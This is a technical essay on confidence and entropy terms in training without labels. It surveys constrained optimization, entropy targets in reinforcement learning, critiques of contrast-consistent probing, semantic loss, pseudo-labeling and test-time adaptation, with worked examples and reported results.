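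Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, traced the full tradeoff curve between translating English into French and into Chinese. They varied the share of French training examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying a fixed weight. All five adaptive algorithms they tested gave results on the same curve, and in most runs the adaptive weights barely changed. One algorithm also cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8.

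Xin and colleagues found that the adaptive algorithms did worse than a well-chosen fixed weight on French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data. A fixed split of roughly 30% to 70% gave the best test results on both languages at once, but the algorithms settled near equal weights. They attribute part of the success reported for such algorithms to poorly tuned baselines. Trying just three learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed.

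These studies tested algorithms that set the balance between tasks automatically, not constraints, which aim for a level the designer specifies. The results still make it doubtful that a constraint would improve the frontier itself. They also show that fixed weights can trace a useful frontier in large neural networks, even though theory guarantees this only for convex problems.

A designer can measure confidence without labels, so they could search for a fixed weight that meets a confidence target, as in the digit experiment. Where such a weight exists, the constraint mainly reduces the number of training runs needed. This could matter a lot for a large language model, where each run takes a lot of compute.

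Constrained training also has limited guarantees. In non-convex problems, which include nearly all neural network training, the plain Lagrangian method can miss some solutions. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that enough damping makes every well-behaved local solution reachable, but only from a nearby starting point. The amount needed depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance, and too much slows training. Their strongest result, convergence from any starting point, covers convex problems with equality constraints.

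Training data causes two further problems. A program usually estimates the violation from a small batch of examples, which makes updates to the multiplier noisy. A model that satisfies a bound on its training questions may also violate it on new ones. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge both problems but respond that fixed penalties don't solve the second one either.

### Entropy targets that adjust their own weight

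Practitioners have used constraints on confidence longest in reinforcement learning, where the constraint normally sets a maximum. Rewarding good actions pushes a model toward always choosing the same action, which stops it from discovering better ones. Developers therefore add an entropy bonus, whose weight is hard to choose.

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) turned the bonus into a constraint. The algorithm, developed for robots and other continuous control tasks, maximizes reward subject to a minimum average entropy. The weight α on entropy is the multiplier, and it changes according to

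α ← α − η × (current entropy − target entropy)

so it rises when the model becomes too predictable and falls when the model is too random. The constraint applies to the average, for the same reason as in the table of 400 questions: a robot should try varied actions where the best one is unclear and act decisively where it is obvious.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, so a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions would have a target of −21. Entropy can be negative because the actions are continuous. A target of −1 per dimension is the entropy of an action spread evenly over about 18% of a range from −1 to 1.

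In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, soft actor-critic with this rule performed well on all the simulated tasks without tuning α separately for each one. A four-legged robot also learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training. The proof that this kind of update converges assumes convexity, which neural networks violate, and the paper reports only that it works in practice.

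Language-model developers adopted similar rules because fixed entropy weights worked poorly. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, a small weight fails to stop entropy from collapsing, while a large one can make it explode. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that many standard training algorithms lower entropy by themselves, and that the numerical precision of the calculations affects how quickly this happens. They argue that developers should monitor and control entropy throughout training.

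The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, uses a low target entropy of 0.2. In natural logarithms, that is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. The entropy weight starts at zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the update rule, in which the weight rises by a fixed step whenever entropy is below the target and falls by the same step otherwise. Skywork's step was 0.005, and the entropy bonus was active only while entropy was at or below the target.

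This rule is cruder than the Lagrangian update because the weight changes by 0.005 whether the model misses the target by a little or a lot. Entropy still generally stayed above 0.2 in Skywork's seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, improved steadily.

Later versions change the target or restrict the weight. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* sets the target from each run's initial entropy and varies the weight by problem difficulty. It reports better accuracy and more varied solutions than competing methods. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) sets upper and lower limits on entropy and keeps the weight within a fixed range, so that a sudden change in entropy can't make the weight overshoot.

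A target for average entropy doesn't specify where the entropy should go. *PAEC* (2026) argues that only a few decisions in a long mathematical solution determine which path it takes, so the position of the entropy matters as well as its amount. It is also unclear how much entropy control contributes to accuracy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have achieved strong results both with and without an entropy bonus.

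These successes show that a training program can hold a model's entropy near a chosen level by adjusting a weight. They are weaker evidence that a confidence floor would work in label-free training. Soft actor-critic and the reasoning models receive a reward from outside the model, such as a robot's speed or a checked answer, which still favours good behaviour while the entropy term keeps the model's choices varied. An objective made of a coherence loss and a confidence floor does not favour true answers over false ones.

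### What a confidence floor assumes

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the target entropy as a hyperparameter, so the designer has to set it. A constraint therefore replaces one unknown number, the penalty weight, with another. The target is easier to interpret, and for yes-or-no questions we can say exactly what we assume when we choose it.

If a model is calibrated, the share of questions on which it is on the correct side of 0.5 equals

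0.5 + average distance of its credences from 0.5

A designer who requires an average distance of at least 0.25 therefore assumes that the model can get at least 75% of the questions right. If it can't, it can meet the requirement only by becoming overconfident.

In the classification experiment, only half of the 400 points belonged to class 0, so a requirement that 70% be assigned to that class did not match the data. The Lagrangian method met the requirement precisely at every large enough step size, and training accuracy fell from 99.75% to 84.25%. Ramirez and colleagues chose the requirement to compare methods, and they could measure the drop in accuracy because they had labels. Without labels, a designer would have seen only that the constraint was met.

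The multiplier doesn't give a reliable warning either. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the model can't satisfy the constraint. But a model can nearly always satisfy a confidence floor by guessing, so the multiplier will usually settle at an ordinary value. If a model can get only 60% of the questions right, training can still meet a floor that requires its probabilities to be an average of 0.25 away from 0.5. The model's average confidence in its chosen answers will then be at least 15 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

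## Which consistent set of beliefs does a confidence term select?

A designer can't tell from the penalty weight or confidence floor which beliefs the model will become confident in. The most confident points in the hull of coherent credences are its corners, and each corner corresponds to one consistent world. A confidence term that treats true and false alike gives every corner the same score, so the choice among them depends on the model's base credences, the way its credences are linked internally, or chance.

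### Why the best answers are corners

A reward is strictly convex if its value at the midpoint of any two different points is less than the average of its values at those points. The sum of squared distances from 0.5 over all statements is strictly convex, and so is negative entropy. Such a reward can be highest only at a corner of the hull. Any other point of the hull lies midway between two different points of the hull, so its reward is less than the average of theirs, and at least one of them has a higher reward.

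The hull's corners are exactly the consistent worlds. The hull contains only weighted averages of those worlds, so it has no other corners, and each world is a corner because a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 can't be an average of other points with coordinates between 0 and 1. With squared distance, each statement adds 0.25 to a corner's score whether it is true or false there, so all corners tie. The hinge margin isn't strictly convex and lets the model stop short of a corner, but it doesn't favour the true corner either.

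With n independent questions there are 2ⁿ corners, and only one matches the real world. Twenty questions give 1,048,576 corners. Logical relations between the questions remove only the corners that contradict themselves. A correct label on one of the independent questions removes half of the remaining corners, including consistent ones.

### Three suspects

Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and a calibrated model gives them credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. These add up to 1, so they are coherent. All three are below 0.5, so a confidence term applied to each credence separately pushes them all to 0, as rounding would. The resulting credences imply that every suspect is innocent, which contradicts the assumption that one is guilty.

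Joint sharpening instead moves probability between the three consistent worlds and ends with the first suspect guilty and the others innocent. This answer is consistent and confident, but it is wrong 60% of the time.

| Credences | Consistent with one culprit | Individual statements right | All three right | Expected squared error per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | yes | – | – | 0.22 |
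| one third each | yes | – | – | 0.22 |
| 0, 0, 0 (clear everyone) | no | 67% | never | 0.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 (name the first) | yes | 60% | 40% | 0.40 |

Naming the first suspect has the worst squared error in the table and gets fewer individual statements right than the inconsistent answer, but it sometimes gets every statement right. If someone has to name a suspect, the first is the best choice. The harm comes from reporting a credence of 1, which hides the 60% chance of error.

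An anchor can make the choice between corners depend on what the model already believed. Let q be the base probabilities of the consistent worlds and p the trained ones, and minimize

KL(p, q) + βH(p) = (1 − β) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

For β below 1, the solution p is proportional to q^(1/(1−β)). This is the sharpening formula from the section on the tradeoff curve, applied to whole worlds, so the credences stay coherent at every β. The first suspect's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.47 at β = 0.5, 0.68 at β = 0.8, 0.90 at β = 0.9 and 0.99 at β = 0.95.

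At β = 1 the first sum disappears, and the best answer puts all the probability on the world that was initially most probable. When β is above 1, that answer is still the best overall, but every corner is better than the points right around it, so training that starts close to the second suspect's corner can stay there.

The most probable world can be improbable. If a calibrated model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 20 independent statements, the world where all 20 are true has a probability of only 12%. A model that commits to that world will be certain of at least one false statement 88% of the time. And if the base credences favour a misconception, the anchor makes the model confident in it.

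### What the CCS loss leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of the corner argument for the CCS loss. Their first theorem applies to any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Suppose the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. Each pair sums to 1 and contains a 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, and the probe's final answers show whether each question has the property.

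Their second theorem is the earlier result that reversing any of a probe's answers leaves the symmetric loss unchanged, and it also covers probes that aren't at a corner. Reversing an answer means subtracting both credences in the pair from 1. For instance, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, which keeps the loss at 0.05 but changes the final answer from 0.75 to 0.25.

A low loss is therefore not evidence that a probe tracks truth. The theorems don't establish which probe training will produce, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested this on three language models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They trained each kind of probe with 50 random seeds and reported all 50 runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

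In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Without these words, the unsupervised methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones on Chinchilla. With them, accuracy fell to 50%. Methods based on principal components and on clustering sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results, and with a substantial number of seeds it identified the added word 100% of the time.

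*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains why the effect of an added word may not cancel even when both statements in a pair end with it. Suppose that, along some direction, the activations for "positive" and "negative" are 5 units apart in Banana prompts and 3 units apart in Shed prompts. Normalization subtracts the average gap of 4, which leaves +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. A probe along this direction can be confident and consistent about every pair while detecting only the word.

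Another experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the statement.

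The effect was weaker in other settings. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes tracked it. On a topic-classification dataset, the principal-component and clustering methods found the right topic on Chinchilla despite the added words.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a subtler prompt, in which Alice answered example questions correctly except when the topic was a company, because she was an anti-capitalist. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then answered as Alice did, wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* could not reproduce this result on three other models.

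### Is truth the most prominent feature?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that the most prominent feature "could turn out to be knowledge". The 71% average that CCS reached on ordinary datasets suggests that the most prominent feature often does correspond to truth. They also discuss a stronger argument that Burns had made, that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so a designer could list them and pick the right one.

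This would greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Settling 1,000 unrelated questions takes 1,000 labels, but picking one of 1,000 candidate features takes as few as ten if each label rules out half of the remaining candidates. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the list could be long, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. The length seems a minor problem, since even a million candidates need only about 20 well-chosen labels. Finding the candidates is harder, and so is knowing the answers to questions on which they disagree. When a model knows more than its judges, those may be the questions the judges get wrong.

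*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tries to make truth more prominent by removing distractions before training. The method averages the two activations of each contrast pair, groups the pairs by these averages, and normalizes each group separately. Banana and Shed prompts should fall into different groups, so normalization subtracts their respective gaps of 5 and 3 units in full. The difference between true and false statements survives because it largely cancels in a pair's average and so doesn't affect the grouping.

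On the open model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words added, and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. The principal-component method improved from 51% to 81% with random words but only from 68% to 69% with Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 94% with random words and 85% with Alice's opinion.

The method removes distractions that are the same for both members of a pair. A widespread false belief differs between the two members, just as a true one does, so grouping by averages can't separate true beliefs from widespread false ones. The paper makes the same point about separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Probes on Mistral-7B also remained sensitive to wording. Telling the model to interpret claims literally raised the accuracy of the principal-component method from 66% to 79%, with or without the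 new normalization.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth stays prominent in more natural data. In one dataset, each statement had a factual rating and an unrelated political leaning, and the prompt to Llama 3.1 8B specified which to judge. Most methods followed the political leaning either way, so they did well when the prompt asked about politics and badly when it asked about facts. Toxicity had the same effect on a dataset of online comments.

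These tests covered prompting methods as well as CCS and principal components, so the problem isn't specific to the CCS loss. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised predictors, and adding labels from an easier task to unsupervised training, but both helped only partially. The unsupervised probes did badly even though the researchers had used labels to choose which end of each probe's direction meant "true".

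They also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the value judgments intermediate scores, but no method did this reliably. A confidence term makes this harder because it rewards a firm answer to every question, including those for which no firm answer is correct.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates how much the result depends on the concepts a model already has. Its method, internal coherence maximization, looks for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Canavan and colleagues note that fine-tuning on these labels has matched fine-tuning on correct labels for small training sets. But in a test where the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better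 than guessing. This failure is unsurprising, since no method could have inferred that preference without labels, but it confirms that the method finds the model's concept of a good poem, which may differ from the designer's.

### A coherence loss that forces certainty

Neuro-symbolic learning trains a neural network to recognize facts in an input, such as which lights are on in a photograph, and uses logical rules to connect those facts. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, describe a common objective in this field, the semantic loss:

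semantic loss = −ln (total probability of the worlds that obey the rules)

In most systems, the network outputs one credence per fact, and the system multiplies them to get the probability of a world, as if the facts were independent. This saves a lot of computation, because the network outputs only one number per fact instead of one per world.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, showed what this shortcut does with a traffic light. The rule is that red and green can't both be on. If the network's credences are r for red and g for green, then under independence

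semantic loss = −ln (1 − rg)

The loss is zero only if r = 0 or g = 0, so the network has to be certain that one particular light is off. Credences of 0.6 for red and 0.4 for green are coherent, because they could mean a 60% chance of red alone and a 40% chance of green alone, but the semantic loss still penalizes them. If training adjusts the two credences directly in small steps, they move to about 0.45 and 0. The network becomes certain that green is off, although the rule does not determine which light is on.

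The suspects' case has the same problem. With three independent outputs, the semantic loss is zero only at the three corners, where one output is 1 and the others are 0, and small steps from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 lead to the first suspect's corner. The semantic loss therefore acts as a confidence term as well as a coherence check, even if the designer never adds a separate one.

Van Krieken and colleagues proved that this holds in general. A network with independent outputs reaches zero loss only if it is certain of enough facts to guarantee that the rules hold. In the traffic-light example, "red is off" is enough. A network that can give every world its own probability doesn't need such certainty. It can assign zero to "both on" and divide the rest among the other three worlds in any proportion.

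### The dispute over independence

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) argue that independence isn't to blame. They point out that van Krieken and colleagues trained only on examples that obey the rule, while the original semantic loss also uses examples that break it.

To test this, they represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labeled each pair of images only by whether it satisfied the rule. One network classified the red light's digit and another classified the green light's. When the training data included violations, the networks learned to recognize all four combinations almost perfectly. Without violations, they classified every pair as "both off".

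Faronius and Dos Martires also tried a single network with a separate output for each of the four worlds, which doesn't assume independence. Even with violations in the training data, the network gave most of the probability to one of the three permitted worlds, regardless of what the permitted images showed. They explain this with a "winner-take-all" theorem from earlier work. Each training step raises a permitted world's score in proportion to the probability it already has, so a small accidental lead grows. A network that can express uncertainty may therefore still lose it during training.

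The experiment with violations contains more supervision than it seems to. A pair can break the rule only if both lights are on, so labeling a pair a violation also correctly labels both images as lit. Once the networks recognize a lit light, they can infer that the other light in a permitted pair is off. Label-free training of a language model is closer to the setting without violations, because the designer requires each set of answers to be consistent but has no examples that show which answers are true.

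*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), which replies to this rebuttal, trains networks on pairs of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, labelled by whether the two differ. Two solutions fit these labels, because a network that classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right. All 20 runs with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them swapped the digits and were highly confident in the swapped reading. CCS has the same symmetry between true and false.

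Independent outputs can't express the right uncertainty here. If the digits differ, the right probabilities are 50% for (0, 1) and 50% for (1, 0). Each digit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, but multiplying the digits' separate probabilities gives 25% to each of the four combinations, so the network would predict the wrong label half the time.

Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network with one output per combination to give 50% to each valid reading, but they needed a different loss, which rewards spreading probability evenly over the permitted worlds. They acknowledge that such networks also drift toward certainty under the ordinary loss, so both sides agree that training can make a network certain without evidence. The two 2025 papers are also compatible. Independence prevents a network from expressing some kinds of uncertainty, and removing it is not enough to keep that uncertainty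 during training.

Another option is to average several networks. In the digit experiment, averaging all 20 runs would give the two readings weights of 45% and 55%, which correctly suggests that the data don't determine which reading is right. Averaging helps only when different runs reach different solutions, so it wouldn't have helped in the Chinchilla experiment with Alice's explicit opinion, where most probes found the same wrong feature.

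### Sharpening only among valid answers

In *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022) encourage certainty. They reason that every input has one right answer, so a network that has learned useful features should put most of its probability on one valid output. This is true of a network that has learned the task, but a network can also concentrate its probability without learning anything.

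An ordinary entropy penalty can make a network confident in an invalid output, as happened when the network cleared all three suspects. Ahmed and colleagues instead minimize the entropy of the distribution over valid worlds only. For independent outputs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the valid worlds have a total probability of 0.448, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. Minimizing the entropy of these three probabilities pushes the network towards the first suspect's guilt rather than towards clearing everyone.

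This restricted entropy has to be used with the semantic loss, because it can be low even when a network gives most of its probability to an invalid world. A network with credences of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.0001 gives about 99% of its probability to the invalid world where nobody is guilty. Its restricted entropy is still low, because the first suspect gets 98% of the probability on valid worlds.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the combination on three tasks in which every training example had a correct label: finding shortest paths in a small grid, completing people's rankings of sushi, and finding cheapest paths on maps from the game Warcraft II. The table shows percentages on test data.

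| Task | Training | Whole answer right | Individual elements right | Answer obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | labels only | 5.6 | 85.9 | 7.0 |
| | + semantic loss | 28.5 | 83.1 | 69.9 |
| | + restricted entropy | 30.1 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Sushi rankings | labels only | 1.0 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| | + semantic loss | 15.0 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| | + restricted entropy | 18.2 | 71.5 | 96.0 |
| Warcraft paths | labels only | 44.8 | 97.7 | 56.9 |
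| | + semantic loss | 50.9 | 97.7 | 67.4 |
| | + restricted entropy | 55.0 | 97.9 | 69.8 |

Adding the restricted entropy term to the semantic loss improved whole-answer accuracy on every task. On the grid, however, the share of valid answers rose by 21.7 percentage points, while the share of correct answers rose by only 1.6 points. As a result, the share of valid grid paths that were correct fell from 41% to 33%. On Warcraft maps, this share rose slightly, from 76% to 79%.

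Once the network had to produce valid answers on the grid and the sushi rankings, it got individual elements right less often but whole answers right more often. The suspects' table shows the same pattern, where the model gets 67% of statements right when it clears everyone and 60% when it names the first suspect.

Ahmed and colleagues also used the method to extract entities and their relations from text, with few labels. On the ACE05 dataset, with 25 labeled examples per relation, 30.8% of answers were entirely right with the semantic loss alone, 31.1% with an ordinary entropy penalty added, and 35.9% with the restricted penalty instead. On SciERC, a dataset of scientific abstracts, the restricted penalty helped with ten or more labels per relation. With three or five, both entropy penalties did slightly worse than the semantic loss alone, though by less than the variation between runs.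 All of these experiments used some labels. Without any, the restricted penalty would still lead to valid and confident answers, but the probabilities the network happened to start with could determine which ones.

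## Why does entropy minimization reinforce a classifier's own mistakes?

On a single input, an entropy penalty only makes the classifier more certain of its leading answer, whether the penalty covers every output or just the logically valid ones. But a classifier uses the same weights for all its inputs, so making one prediction more certain also changes the others. This can correct the remaining errors in a group of similar inputs if the classifier is already right about most of them, but it spreads the mistake if the classifier is wrong about most of them. The best evidence for both outcomes comes from image classification, where researchers could measure accuracy against labels even when training didn't use them.

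### Class boundaries in sparse regions

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. The unlabeled examples help only if an input's position in the input space is related to its label. The usual assumption is that inputs form dense clusters with one label each, so the boundary between classes should run through a sparse region.

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, turned this assumption into an objective to minimize:

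labeled loss + λ × (total entropy of the predictions on unlabeled examples)

The labeled loss is minus the log-probability of the correct labels. The second term, the entropy on unlabeled examples, is small when few of them lie near a decision boundary, because entropy is high there. Grandvalet and Bengio expected the method to help when the classes overlap little. The method also requires the classifier's credences to change smoothly between inputs. Otherwise they could jump from 0 to 1 in the gap between two examples, and the total entropy would be low even if the boundary ran through the middle of a cluster.

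In 75 simulated setups, the average error rate with the entropy term was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% using labeled examples alone and 10.4% with every example labeled. Most of the benefit came when the classes were well separated. Grandvalet and Bengio also tested a case where the assumption was false, because the true boundary cut each cluster in half. The entropy term did almost no harm there because cross-validation set λ close to zero. Cross-validation scores each setting on held-out labeled examples, so this safeguard isn't available to a designer without labels.

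### How a mistake spreads

Take a logistic classifier whose credence in "yes" is p = σ(s), where the score s is θ · x + b. With entropy in natural logarithms, gradient descent pushes each score by an amount proportional to

s × p(1 − p)

This raises positive scores and lowers negative ones.

Suppose three unlabeled examples have scores of −1.5, −1 and 0.3, and the right answer to all three is "yes". The classifier's credences in "yes" are 0.18, 0.27 and 0.57, so it gets only the third right. To keep the arithmetic simple, training adjusts only b, which all three share, with a step size of 1.

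1. The three examples push b by −0.22, −0.20 and +0.07. The average is −0.12, so b falls by that amount and the third score drops to 0.18, although its own push was upward.
2. The third example now pushes up by only 0.05. This time b falls by 0.13, and the third score drops to 0.06.
3. After another step the third score is −0.09 and its credence is 0.48. All three answers are now wrong, and all three push b down.

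The average entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.76 bits, but accuracy also fell, from one in three to zero. If the scores had been 1.5, 1 and −0.3, the same steps in the opposite direction would have corrected the only mistake. When training also adjusts θ, an update from one example, x, changes the score of another, x′, in proportion to x · x′ + 1, so the scores of examples with similar features tend to move together.

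A correct label on the third example can stop the spread if λ is small enough. The labeled loss pushes b up by 1 − p, or 0.43, while the two unlabeled examples together push it down by 0.42λ. At λ = 0.5 the upward push is larger, and the classifier ends up answering "yes" confidently on all three examples. At λ = 1 the pushes nearly cancel and both mistakes remain. At λ = 2 training settles where the credence in the labeled example is 0.29, so the classifier gets that one wrong too.

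### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) replaced the entropy term with hard pseudo-labels, recomputed at every update. Lee kept their weight at zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data) and raised it steadily to 3 by epoch 600, because a high weight too early disrupts learning from the real labels. On handwritten digits, pseudo-labels lowered the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100 labeled examples, and from 3.7% to 2.8% with 3,000. However, Lee chose some settings using another 1,000 labeled examples, so the result doesn't show that 100 labels are enough.

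Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied confirmation bias, in which a network that trains on its own incorrect pseudo-labels becomes more confident in them and harder to correct. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only labeled images for the first ten epochs. They then updated the pseudo-labels at the end of each epoch and kept them as probabilities instead of rounding them.

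They tested two remedies. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion, which discourages extreme credences. The other puts at least 16 labeled images in each batch of 100. Without this minimum, a training set with 500 labels supplies about one labeled image per batch. The table shows error rates on held-out images.

| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
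|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| + at least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| + mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| + both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Training on labeled images alone gave error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labels therefore seem to have raised the error with 500 labels and lowered it with 4,000, though the comparison is loose because the labels-only networks used a different test set and extra data augmentation. Putting more labeled images in each batch gives the correct labels more influence, much as lowering λ does in the three-example calculation. Too many can hurt, however, and requiring 64 per batch raised the error with 500 labels to 19.4%. How well the remedies work also depends on the network. A smaller network of a different design still had an error of 29.5% with both remedies, and adding dropout and more augmentation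 lowered it to 10.9%.

Arazo and colleagues included an entropy penalty in all these runs, and they measured what its weight does when both remedies are in use:

| Weight on entropy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with 500 labels | 23.5% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Error with 4,000 labels | 7.2% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 8.8% |

With few labels, an entropy weight that was too small hurt accuracy about as much as one that was too large. With more labels, the choice of weight hardly mattered. These runs also included a term that discourages putting every image in one class. When that term was weak, an entropy weight of 2 raised the error to 84% with 500 labels, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

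Fixing the pseudo-labels in advance can also weaken the feedback. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that doing so stabilized reinforcement learning on a language model's own majority votes.

### What a confidence threshold trades away

Another defense is to train only on confident pseudo-labels. *FixMatch* (2020) alters each unlabeled image twice, once mildly and once strongly. If the credence in the top class for the mild version exceeds a threshold, that class becomes the pseudo-label for the strong version. Otherwise the image doesn't contribute to that step. Training on the mild version itself would teach the network little, because at a credence of 0.97 the push on the top class's score is only 0.03. The network is usually less sure about the strong version, so the push there is larger.

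A higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels. Suppose a calibrated classifier is given 1,000 unlabeled images and assigns its top class a probability of 0.97 for 400 of them, 0.85 for 300 and 0.6 for 300.

| Threshold | Images used | Wrong pseudo-labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 177 | 17.7% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 57 | 8.1% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |

The strictest threshold discards the images the classifier is unsure about, which are the ones it could learn most from. *Transferable Candidate Proposal with Bounded Uncertainty* (2023) notes that a fixed threshold of 0.95, FixMatch's setting for CIFAR-10, can slow learning early on, when few predictions pass. Later variants therefore adjust the threshold during training.

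A confidence threshold only filters out mistakes that the classifier is unsure about. Arazo and colleagues found that confirmation bias sharply increases the classifier's certainty in its wrong predictions, so more of them could pass the threshold as training continues.

Studies differ on how many labeled images a batch should contain. *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022) reports that FixMatch did better in its own tests with a larger share of unlabeled images, while Arazo and colleagues got better results by guaranteeing a minimum number of labeled ones. FixMatch's confidence threshold may explain the difference, since it discards many of the unlabeled images in each batch.

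### Entropy minimization after deployment

A classifier trained on clean photographs may later have to classify foggy or noisy images, or images from a new camera, without any labels for them. Test-time adaptation continues training on these images. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) minimizes the entropy of the predictions on each incoming batch. It recomputes the averages and variances used to normalize the network's activations, and uses the entropy gradient to adjust only the scale and shift applied after normalization, which make up less than 1% of the parameters.

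On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalization statistics alone. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, recomputing these statistics cut the error rate from 67.2% to 42.6%, and entropy minimization cut it further to 37.3%. Entropy minimization therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the total reduction on CIFAR-100.

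Wang and colleagues rely on parameters shared across a batch to stop each prediction from moving to its top class. Sharing parameters makes improvement possible, but it also lets mistakes spread from one prediction to others. When they adapted a classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

*RDumb* (2023) tested the adaptation methods of the time on long streams of changing corruptions. All of them collapsed in some settings and ended up less accurate than a model that never adapts. Resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked better.

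### Why adaptation helps at first and hurts later

*The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tracked the network's embeddings, its internal representations of images, over 50,000 steps. Entropy minimization kept pulling the embeddings into tighter clusters. Early on, these clusters stayed near the embeddings of the original training images, and accuracy rose more where clustering improved more (correlation 0.70). Later, the clusters drifted away from them, and accuracy fell further where the drift was larger (correlation −0.79). The final layer doesn't change during adaptation, so it remains suited to embeddings like those of the training images.

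One experiment by Press and colleagues doesn't fit the simple account of spreading mistakes. They removed every image that the classifier initially got right, which was 45% of the adaptation set. Adapting to the remaining images, all misclassified, still raised accuracy on other images by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the full set. This differs from the three-example calculation, where training only on mistakes could never help.

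The likely explanation is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so mistakes can be scattered over many of them and partly cancel out, leaving a shared correction for the noise. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) supports this with measurements of how often a classifier predicted each class before and after adaptation. With the type and level of noise that Press and colleagues used, the predictions stayed spread out, and the most common class received only 0.3% of them after adaptation. In heavy fog, the classifier labeled 25.5% of the images "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% after, although the true share was 0.2%.

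Nielen and colleagues found the same pattern in images of breast tissue. A classifier trained at one hospital labeled 85% of the images from another hospital "normal", although about half contained tumors. Before adaptation, it must have missed at least 70% of the images with tumors. Adaptation then raised the share of "normal" predictions to 100%. At a third hospital, adaptation lowered the share from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true share of 49.8%.

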